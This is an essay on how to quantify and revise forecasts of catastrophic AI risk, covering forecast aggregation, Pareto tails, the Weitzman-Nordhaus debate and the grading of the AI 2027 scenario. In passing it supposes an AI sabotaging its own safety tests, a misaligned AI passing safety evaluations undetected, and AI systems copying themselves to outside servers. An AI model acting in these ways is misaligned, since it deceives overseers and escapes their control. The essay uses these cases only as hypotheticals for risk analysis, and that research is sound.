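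|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 2% | 2.4% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 10% | 31% |

Combining the medians gives 4%, but nobody in the table puts the overall risk at 4%, and the median of their overall risks is 2.4%. The 4% from the LEAP figures therefore only illustrates the method. Researchers who want an overall forecast should ask each person for the probability of every scenario and the risk within it, calculate that person's overall risk, and only then summarise the group.

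Superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's six premises in 2023 provided a real example of this. Multiplying their median answers gives a 0.2% chance of catastrophe by 2070, but their median answer for the whole argument was 1%. Some of the gap may come from multiplying medians, and some from the tendency that Soares described. They gave 40% to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, where Carlsmith had given 95%. Using their 40% in his calculation cuts his estimate from 5.1% to 2.2%, although that premise concerns what is valuable rather than what AI will do.

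The labels "slow" and "rapid" also describe AI only in 2030, while the forecasts run to 2100. A forecaster could expect AI to still be an assistant in 2030 and become superintelligent in 2045, and the danger from that superintelligence would count towards the 2% for slow progress.

The LEAP scenarios also did not specify how people respond to danger, so forecasters had to supply their own assumptions. The Delphi study, by contrast, asked for separate estimates with and without new precautions. Both optimists and pessimists in LEAP wrote that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The 10% estimate therefore already includes some adaptation, but nobody knows how much. A reader who cuts it to 5% because they are sure governments will act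 may be counting the same response twice.

Two forecasters can also agree on a 10% risk for different reasons. One sees a 50% chance of an effective response, with a 4% risk if it comes and 16% if it doesn't. The other sees a 90% chance of an effective response, with a 5% risk if it comes and 55% if it doesn't. If governments then ignore a major warning event and both forecasters conclude that no effective response will come, the first should raise the estimate to 16% and the second to 55%. A scenario writer can reveal this difference by splitting the rapid case into versions with and without an effective response, and asking separately how likely the response is.

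## Calculating how much rare outcomes contribute

The forecaster who is 90% sure of an effective response still puts the overall risk at 10%, and 5.5 of those 10 percentage points come from the one case in ten where no effective response arrives. Averages often depend mostly on unlikely cases like this one. People call such cases "the tail", but they use the term in two senses.

The tail of *losses* consists of the few events that would do far more damage than the rest, such as an engineered pandemic. People can shrink this tail by limiting how much damage a single event can do. The tail of *models* consists of the few plausible views of the world on which catastrophe is likely. Someone might give a 1% chance to the view that any sufficiently capable AI will try to seize power. That view is already either true or false, so research could settle it.

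### When a few events do most of the damage

The standard model of heavy-tailed losses is the *Pareto distribution*. If *L* is the smallest loss that counts, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount *x* is

(*L* / *x*)^α

The number α is the *tail exponent*, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Losses above $1 billion are a hundred times rarer than losses above $100 million if α is 2, but only ten times rarer if α is 1.

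The worst fraction *p* of events begins at a loss of *L* × *p*^(−1/α). When α is above 1, the average loss is *L* × α/(α − 1), and the average among events beyond any threshold is that threshold multiplied by the same factor. The factor cancels, so the worst fraction *p* of events accounts for this share of the expected loss:

*p*^(1 − 1/α)

| Tail exponent α | Share from the worst 1% of events | Share from the worst 0.01% |
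|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% |

Suppose AI incidents cost at least $10 million each and α is 1.1. The median incident costs about $19 million, but the average is $110 million, and 93% of incidents cost less than the average. The worst 1% each cost at least about $660 million and together account for two-thirds of the expected loss. An analyst with a record of 50 incidents has a 60% chance of having seen none of these. In that case, the average calculated from the record will be far too low, and the analyst won't be able to tell from the record alone.

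### The case against single-number forecasts

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argued in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that nobody should forecast such quantities with a single number. Research groups had published precise forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, and critics had attacked the ones that turned out wrong. Taleb and his coauthors thought both sides were mistaken, and that the forecasters would have been mistaken even if their numbers had come true.

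Their argument relies on the law of large numbers, by which the average of a sample approaches the true average as the sample grows. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average for the sample to approach. If α is between 1 and 2, the sample average can converge so slowly that nobody will ever have enough data. At an α of about 1.13, a forecaster would need 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a normal distribution. As a rule of thumb, they treat anything with an α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice.

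They also showed that ordinary uncertainty about growth can produce heavy tails. Suppose an AI-written computer worm does damage that grows at a constant but unknown weekly rate. The possible rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20%, so higher rates are progressively less likely. The damage after *t* weeks then has a Pareto tail with α = 5/*t*, so α is 2.5 after two weeks, 1.25 after four, and 1 after five, when the average damage becomes infinite. A real worm would run out of computers to infect, so its average damage would be finite. But the example shows why a long scenario with compounding growth needs more than a best guess about the growth rate.

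Most forecasting surveys ask for the chance that harm exceeds a threshold, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. Taleb and colleagues accept that people can forecast such chances well, but consider them useless for managing risk because they leave out how far the harm exceeds the threshold. Insurers use the *expected shortfall*, the average loss when it exceeds the threshold. Suppose two kinds of AI accident each have a 1% chance of costing more than $1 billion. If the tail exponent α is 2 for one and 1.1 for the other, their average losses beyond the threshold are $2 billion and $11 billion.

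"Useless" seems too strong for AI, though. A survey that asks about 50 deaths, a million deaths and 800 million deaths gives three points on the curve, enough to judge roughly how heavy the tail is. The evidence for heavy tails also comes from other kinds of disaster. Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 pandemics that each killed more than 1,000 people and estimated an α below 1, but nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters. An AI that copies itself could plausibly do damage that multiplies like an infection, while a badly designed medical system might harm one patient at a time.

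### Capped losses and invented exponents

A disaster can't kill more people than are alive, so the death toll has a limit of eight billion. This limit makes the average death toll finite for any α, but the average still depends heavily on α. In the table, the death toll follows a Pareto distribution that starts at 1,000 and stops at eight billion.

| Tail exponent α | Expected deaths per disaster |
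|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 million |
| 0.8 | 116,000 |
| 1 | 17,000 |
| 1.5 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 |

At an α of 0.5, half of the expected deaths come from the 0.035% of disasters that kill everyone. Lowering α from 1.5 to 0.8 multiplies the answer by nearly 40, and no data on AI favour either value. An analyst who picks 1.1 because pandemics and wars have heavy tails is guessing, so it is more honest to show the whole table than a single figure that looks like a measurement.

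The limit is also open to dispute. It is eight billion if we count only people alive now, but much higher if we also count the generations that would never be born. This choice matters a great deal when the distribution has a heavy tail.

### When a few models contain most of the risk

Unlikely models can account for most of the estimated risk even if every catastrophe is the same size. For example, a forecaster might give 90% probability to a view on which the risk of human extinction is 0.1%, 9% to one on which it is 5%, and 1% to one on which it is 60%.

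| View | Weight | Risk on that view | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to control | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| AI is hard to control | 9% | 5% | 0.45 points |
| AI is almost impossible to control | 1% | 60% | 0.60 points |
| Total | 100% | | 1.14% |

The median risk is 0.1%, but the mean is 1.14%. More than half of the mean comes from the view that AI is almost impossible to control, which the forecaster considers 99% likely to be wrong. In 10,000 worlds that matched these beliefs, there would be 114 extinctions, 60 of them in the 100 worlds where that view is correct.

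The forecaster should therefore use 1.14% to decide what a precaution is worth, and the median to describe what the risk probably is. Both numbers are correct, so people who quote different ones can appear to disagree when they don't.

The mean depends heavily on a weight that nobody can judge precisely. If the forecaster moves one percentage point of weight from the first view to the last, the mean rises to 1.74%. If research rules out the last view, the mean falls to 0.55%.

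### A simulation of Carlsmith's estimate

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) used a simulation to look for this pattern in people's real estimates. Alex Bates, a health economist who also writes as Froolow, asked 42 readers of three online forums for conditional probabilities adapted from Carlsmith's six premises. Fourteen considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying the typical answers for each step gave an 18.7% chance that an AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, assuming people build AI with general human-level abilities.

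Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, the computer picked a random respondent's answer for each step, perhaps Alice's for the difficulty of alignment and Bob's for whether people could contain the AI, and multiplied the picks. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Low results are common because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers for the other steps can't make up for it, since no probability exceeds 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a risk of 1.3%.

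Bates summarised the simulations as a risk of 1.6%, using the *geometric mean of odds*. This method converts each probability to odds (5% becomes 1 to 19), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of simulations, and converts the result back to a probability. It gives extremely low estimates much more influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the same simulations was 9.65%.

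A reader pointed out that that figure didn't require a computer. When the picks are independent, the average product must approach the product of the averages, which Bates worked out as 9.74%. The 18.7% was also a product of averages, but geometric ones. So the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average at each stage. The simulation's contribution is the spread of results.

Several readers thought that 1.6% was the wrong number to act on. One described a bet that you have either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, with each equally likely. You gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet is worth taking, with an average gain of $5. The geometric mean of odds gives only about 9%, which would lead you to turn the bet down. The method may still be a sensible way to combine different people's forecasts of the same event. Bates defended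 it on those grounds, though without much conviction.

The more serious objection is that mixing people's answers step by step ignores the correlation between them. Suppose Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so their average is 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of the resulting combinations take some answers from Aida and some from Bjorn, a view that neither of them holds. Real optimists and pessimists probably differ for reasons that affect many steps at once.

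When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary average rose from about 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric average from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates considered the difference tolerable because the estimate was already uncertain by a factor of ten, but mixing answers from different respondents had removed nearly half of the ordinary average risk. Grossi (2025) makes a related point in *What are the odds?* about the four ways to survive in *AI Survival Stories*. He argues that someone with no reason to favour any answer should put the chance of doom higher than it first appears, because the layers of protection depend on one another.

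The result also depends on a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric figure rose to about 7%. And the simulation treats disagreement between respondents as if it were a spread of possible worlds. If all 42 had answered 50% to every question, it would have shown no spread, even if each was unsure whether the right answer was 1% or 99%.

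Most of this doesn't affect Bates's practical advice. A homeowner with a 10% chance of a fire each year would buy expensive insurance. If the builder then says that houses wired by one electrician have a 50% risk and all others 1%, the homeowner should find out who did the wiring. Similarly, Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

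### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

A very low estimate has its own hidden tail, which is the chance that its author has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe *if* the argument behind it is sound. The probability that a reader should use is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

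where *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader sees a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times what the report claims, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. To judge an argument, Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether its theory is adequate, whether its model applies the theory properly, and whether the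 calculations are correct.

An extreme case comes from physicists who assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. His theory may well imply a probability that low, but nobody can be that sure the theory is correct.

The correction matters much less for larger estimates. If an argument puts AI risk at 5%, and there is a 5% chance that it is flawed and a 10% risk if so, the answer only moves to 5.25%. It matters far more for the 0.01% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. A reader who sees a 5% chance that their shared reasoning is flawed, and a 2% risk if it is, should use about 0.11%, eleven times their figure. (If the superforecasters had already allowed for being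 wrong, this would count the same doubt twice.)

Doubt about an argument can also lower a risk estimate, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% should lower it for this reason. Ord and colleagues accept this, and say that the correction raises only estimates that are already extremely low. A second, independent argument for safety also lowers the estimate, because both arguments would have to fail.

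The formula's obvious weakness is that the risk if the argument is flawed is mostly a guess. If the reader of the one-in-a-billion report had put that risk at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the answer would have been two in a billion. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than for replacing it.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme outcomes

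Economists have argued about how far rare outcomes should govern climate policy. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) presents what Weitzman called the *dismal theorem*, which says that under certain conditions the expected loss from a rare catastrophe is infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

The first of the theorem's two conditions is that the probabilities have a heavy tail, which Weitzman thought limited knowledge would produce. Someone who estimates the spread of a bell curve from little data should allow for the true spread being larger than it looks, and so give extreme values a higher probability. Weitzman examined 22 studies of how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. After allowing for extra releases of greenhouse gases from thawing soils and the seabed, he put the chance of more than 10°C of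 warming at roughly 5% and of more than 20°C at 1%.

People must also value an extra dollar more as their consumption falls. In the formula that he and many other economists use, an extra dollar is worth *c*^(−γ) to someone whose consumption is *c*, where γ measures aversion to risk. If γ is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to people who have lost half of their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99%. The value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If it grows faster than the probabilities shrink, the expected loss is infinite.

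Weitzman wanted anyone who bases a cost-benefit analysis on the middle of the distribution to explain why the bad tail doesn't matter. He did not conclude that governments should spend everything they have on the climate.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem leads to unreasonable conclusions. If people could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion, Weitzman's formula would have them pay even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻²⁰, or far smaller still, with almost a million zeros between the decimal point and the first one. Societies accept tiny chances of extinction when prevention is ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus treated extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also used evidence from ancient ice to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide can't cause more than about 12°C of warming. Either limit, on how bad extinction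 is or on how much warming can occur, removes the infinity from Weitzman's result.

He then checked how heavy the tail of economic disasters has been. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, the tail exponent for large falls in output was about 4, or 2.4 for the very worst. In his simplified version of the theorem, the loss is infinite only if γ exceeds the exponent by more than 1. With an exponent of 3, γ would have to be above 4, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe. This evidence is weaker than his other points, because every country in the data had neighbours that could trade with it and send aid, and in a global catastrophe there would be no outside help.

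Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He replied that an upper limit on warming doesn't settle much, because the loss is still limited only by something like the value of civilisation. He also noted that Nordhaus's model estimates the damage from extreme warming by extending a curve fitted to mild warming. Almost any curve fits mild warming, but different curves give enormously different estimates for extreme warming.

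Nordhaus seems right that the expected loss is finite, and Weitzman seems right that most of it may still come from the tail. *Why Extremely Unlikely Climate Events Matter* (Quiggin, 2018) estimates that outcomes with a probability of 5% or less account for around half or more of the expected loss from climate change. Nordhaus accepted that tail events can be extremely important, and listed "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that make them worth attention.

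His paper also gives a test that scenario writers can use. A city might write its building code for earthquakes that happen once a century, then redo the analysis for those that happen once in 1,000 years, 10,000 years, and so on. If the safe distance from the fault stays at 100 metres, the tail is irrelevant. If the distance rises but settles, the tail matters and the city can still choose a distance. If it keeps rising, there is no best policy. In the earlier Pareto example with an α of 1.1, the calculated expected loss does settle, but very slowly. A calculation that ignores the worst 1% of events captures 34% of the expected loss, one that ignores only the worst 0.01% captures 57%, and one that ignores only the worst millionth captures 72%.

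Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem contains no policies, while a decision depends on the difference a policy makes. This applies to AI too. Suppose a licensing law would halve the chance of an attack on the power grid but do nothing about a superintelligence built in secret. The expected loss from the superintelligence may be far larger, but it is the same with or without the law, so it doesn't affect whether the law is worth passing.

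### Decisions driven by tiny probabilities

Putting a finite value on extinction prevents infinite spending but can still lead to odd decisions. If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, extinction costs $8 quadrillion. Deflecting the asteroid for $10 trillion is then worthwhile if the chance of a collision is above one in 800. If the chance is one in ten billion, deflecting it is worth up to $800,000. But someone who also counts ten quadrillion future people at the same value would pay up to $1 trillion to remove that same risk.

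Philosophers call this kind of problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. However unlikely the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt. The best answer is probably that nobody can estimate such chances well enough to act on them. For example, a $1 trillion asteroid programme might have a one-in-ten-billion chance of causing a disaster, perhaps by sending a harmless asteroid towards the Earth, and no one could tell whether that chance is larger than the chance of preventing one.

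*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny". This is fair for the main estimates. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a median risk of 2% by 2100 even with slow progress, and people insure their homes against fire although the annual chance of one is well below 2%. But a 2% risk from AI in general doesn't justify a large programme against one elaborate route to extinction with a probability of one in a billion.

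There is also a political objection. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and gives limits on open AI models as an example. The objection is strongest when a small group of experts supplies a high estimate and other people bear the burden. But a government that does nothing also relies on an estimate, since it must think the risk is low enough to accept. When estimates are unreliable, it is sensible to prefer measures that would still be worthwhile if the risk were ten times lower, such as monitoring laboratories' stocks of dangerous ingredients.

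### What to report besides the mean

Decisions about precautions need the mean, but it hides most of what a reader needs to check it. A forecaster can add the following without much extra work:

- The risk under each view of the world, the weight on each, and the median.
- The share of the mean that comes from the most pessimistic view, and what the mean would be if that view had half or twice the weight.
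- The chance of exceeding several levels of harm, with the average harm beyond each.
- The results for several tail exponents and for different limits on the loss.
- For a very low estimate, the chance that the reasoning is wrong and the risk if it is.

The weights also determine how much new evidence should change the estimate. Suppose an AI sabotages its own safety tests, and that this is ten times as likely to happen if AI is almost impossible to control as it is otherwise. The forecaster with the three views should then raise the weight on the most pessimistic view from 1% to about 9%, which raises the overall risk estimate from 1.14% to 6%.

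## Checking a scenario against events and revising it

A forecaster who plans to raise a risk estimate from 1.14% to 6% if an AI sabotages its own safety tests has to decide what counts as sabotage. If they decide after the event, their answer will probably depend on their existing views, because someone who thinks AI is easy to control can call apparent sabotage a bug. It is better to write down beforehand which observations would count against the scenario.

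Readers can check much of a long scenario before its end date. A story that ends in 2040 usually includes predictions for 2027 and 2028. If it has several branches, some early events will be more likely on one branch than another. Some of its assumptions may have failed already, and these are the easiest to check. For example, no leading American company now seems to have as much room for delay as Karnofsky gave Magma.

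### Writing an indicator

An *indicator* is an observation that the writer has decided in advance to look for. It needs a measure, a date and a consequence for the scenario. "AI companies will become more careful" has none of these. The thresholds in the example indicators below are invented.

| Measure | Date | Result to look for | Change to the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the White House accord that have hired an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | Fewer than four of the six | Double the delay in the response rule |
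| Time a rival needs to match the leading developer's score on an independent capability index | End of 2027 | More than six months | Give more weight to the branch in which one AI controls everyone's defences |
| Longest halt in training by all the leading developers at once | End of 2027 | Six months or more | Move later capability dates back by the length of the halt |
| Share of large public buildings with germ-killing lamps or good filters | End of 2028 | More than 10% | Lower the spread of the pathogen |

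An indicator helps distinguish two branches only if it is much more likely on one of them. Suppose a writer gives equal weight to a branch in which one company pulls ahead and a branch in which several stay close. Rapid revenue growth might have an 80% chance on the first and 70% on the second, so observing it would raise the first branch's weight only from 50% to 53%. A six-month lead might have a 60% chance on the first and 5% on the second. Observing it would raise the first branch's weight from 50% to 92%, and failing to observe it would lower that weight to 30%.

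A prediction with a clear date can still be worded too vaguely to check. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's reply to AI 2027, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will not be "meaningfully self-improving". But some people would already call the attack on Hugging Face scary, and it is unclear whether a company whose researchers work twice as fast with AI has a self-improving AI. A clearer prediction would be that no outside evaluator will find that AI has tripled a leading company's rate of progress.

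Indicators can also stop working. METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without, and the early-2025 tools slowed them down. When METR repeated the experiment, developers had become reluctant to work without AI (METR, 2026). If developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most, the measured benefit will be too low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A scenario that runs to 2040 should therefore name a second measure in case the first fails.

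### How AI 2027's predictions for 2025 turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, graded the scenario's first nine months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, where a pace of 1 means exactly on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication instead of two, so this prediction ran at roughly a third of the expected pace.

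| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | A central path from the authors' model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
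| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Higher than the authors now think it was | Behind pace |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, with a range of 58% to 66% depending on the method. They averaged within each category first and then across categories, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and they thought a simple average gave that subject too much weight. The simple average was 75%, and the median was 84%. Averaging by category is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen it before seeing the results.

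The coding result also depends on what counts as the prediction. The original graph contained an error, and measured against its line, progress ran at only 0.66 times the predicted pace. The research speed-up scored badly for a different reason. The AI Futures Project replied that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, because METR's trial had not yet come out. Its estimate for late 2025 was therefore close to what it had originally assumed for the start of the story.

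Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing these figures by the estimated pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July 2026 and to 70–90% in August. The same division gives the other dates in the table.

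| Pace relative to AI 2027 | Transition begins | Transition ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

This assumes a constant pace. In February the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

They graded the rest of the story by commenting on the text, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI assistants that could order food or book travel did appear, and few people used them. Coding agents began saving programmers hours of work. They admit that some predictions were easy, such as one about written rules for how a model should behave, which companies already had. They also predicted that models would no longer behave as outrageously in real use as some had in 2023 and 2024, which may have been wrong. In July 2025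 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly prompted it.

The most important miss is also among the qualitative predictions. AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found a gap of zero to two months between the top American companies. The "race" ending depends on the larger gap, because Kokotajlo's answer to Buterin was that no rival would be close enough to help people defend themselves. Several companies now seem to be within three months of the frontier, which was one of his two conditions for being more optimistic. A scenario can therefore predict revenue and computing power well even when the assumption most important to its ending is failing.

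The authors also named figures to check at the end of 2026, including annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company. They doubted that even these figures would be enough to tell whether the transition begins in 2027.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The authors changed their minds in November because of evidence from inside Anthropic. METR's researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration came from AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

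Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the study at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of Anthropic's spending on AI agents, and it held about 15 interviews. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

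METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4.

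METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, but said that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff said they thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that its index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

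Readers can't verify much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. A scenario writer can cite the doubling as METR's conclusion but can't recalculate the 80%.

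Outsiders can at least test whether public data show an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures, then compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four. Anyone can repeat this test, though it doesn't identify the cause.

Anthropic's threshold shows that an indicator can be hard to apply even when it is numerical. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of this statement was less certain, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the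 July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A better rule would be to act once there is, say, a 30% chance that the true figure exceeds 2. This would also reduce the temptation to report a number just below the threshold.

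### The November forecast and its condition

Five days after METR's study came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the factor due to AI is 1 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.72. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speedup of 1.7 was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Nine months earlier, two of them had found that events were running behind it.

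Their forecasts concern a *superhuman AI researcher*, a system so capable that a company would rather have it and dismiss its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. In November, he and all his co-authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028.

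The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest came from keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved that date later. They had not settled why the model had been wrong. The largest reason for the change was a study whose best evidence isn't public.

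The forecast is also conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The project's timelines describe progress about as fast as is technically feasible, and several developers have already paused some of their work. If the whole industry stops for eight months in 2027 and no superhuman researcher arrives by December, the forecast hasn't failed. But the project should specify how long a slowdown must last to count as substantial, or critics will suspect any pause can serve as an excuse. A reader who wants an unconditional date also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is.

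A change in someone's forecast does not itself test the scenario. When Kokotajlo's forecasts lengthened in 2025, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus announced the change in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* and said that AGI was not coming in 2027. Kokotajlo's forecasts have since shortened again. Neither change shows whether Marcus was right. Readers should look at what caused each change, because the same few people changed their forecasts both times.

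### What grading cannot show

Good predictions about AI capabilities don't confirm a scenario's assumptions about institutions. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted much of the technology correctly, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that one social effect it predicted, a rise in AI-generated propaganda, did not happen. Likewise, a correct forecast of coding ability in 2027 doesn't show that a company's leaders will ignore a warning, or that a government will be unable to stop them.

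Correct capability predictions may not even settle arguments about capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect the same test scores but disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. It describes this disagreement over meaning as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. If both correctly predict the same scores, neither has a reason to change their view.

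The "race" ending assumes that the AI is misaligned, which is even harder to grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. AI 2027 predicted that the researchers in its scenario would be unable to tell. So if every model passes its safety tests for a year, that is roughly what we would expect under either ending, and it should hardly change anyone's view of which is more likely.

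We also have only one history, which isn't enough to test a small probability. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2040 at 1% and another at 10%, and 2040 arrives without one. The first gave this outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%. Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now put about 52% on the first and 48% on the second. It would take about 32 independent histories, all free of catastrophe, to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1.

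The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that the danger was small. Suppose that on one view the risk is 2% whatever anybody does, and on another it is 20% without inspections and 2% with them. If inspections are in place, the risk is the same on both views, so the absence of a catastrophe can't distinguish between them. The inspectors' records might, if they list what the inspectors found and what would have happened without the inspections. The second view would look much weaker if the inspectors found nothing in ten years, and much stronger if they stopped three AI systems that were copying themselves to outside servers.

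### Revising the scenario

Changing one assumption usually means changing several later steps. If a writer corrects AI 2027's gap between American companies to two months, the leading company has less time to pause and the value of stealing its model falls. Other companies' AI systems may also be able to help with defence, or to join an attack, as Finnveden suggested. If the writer changes only the gap, the scenario will include rivals who are two months behind in 2027 but absent without explanation by 2030. Noting beside each step which assumptions it relies on helps a later author find everything that has to change.

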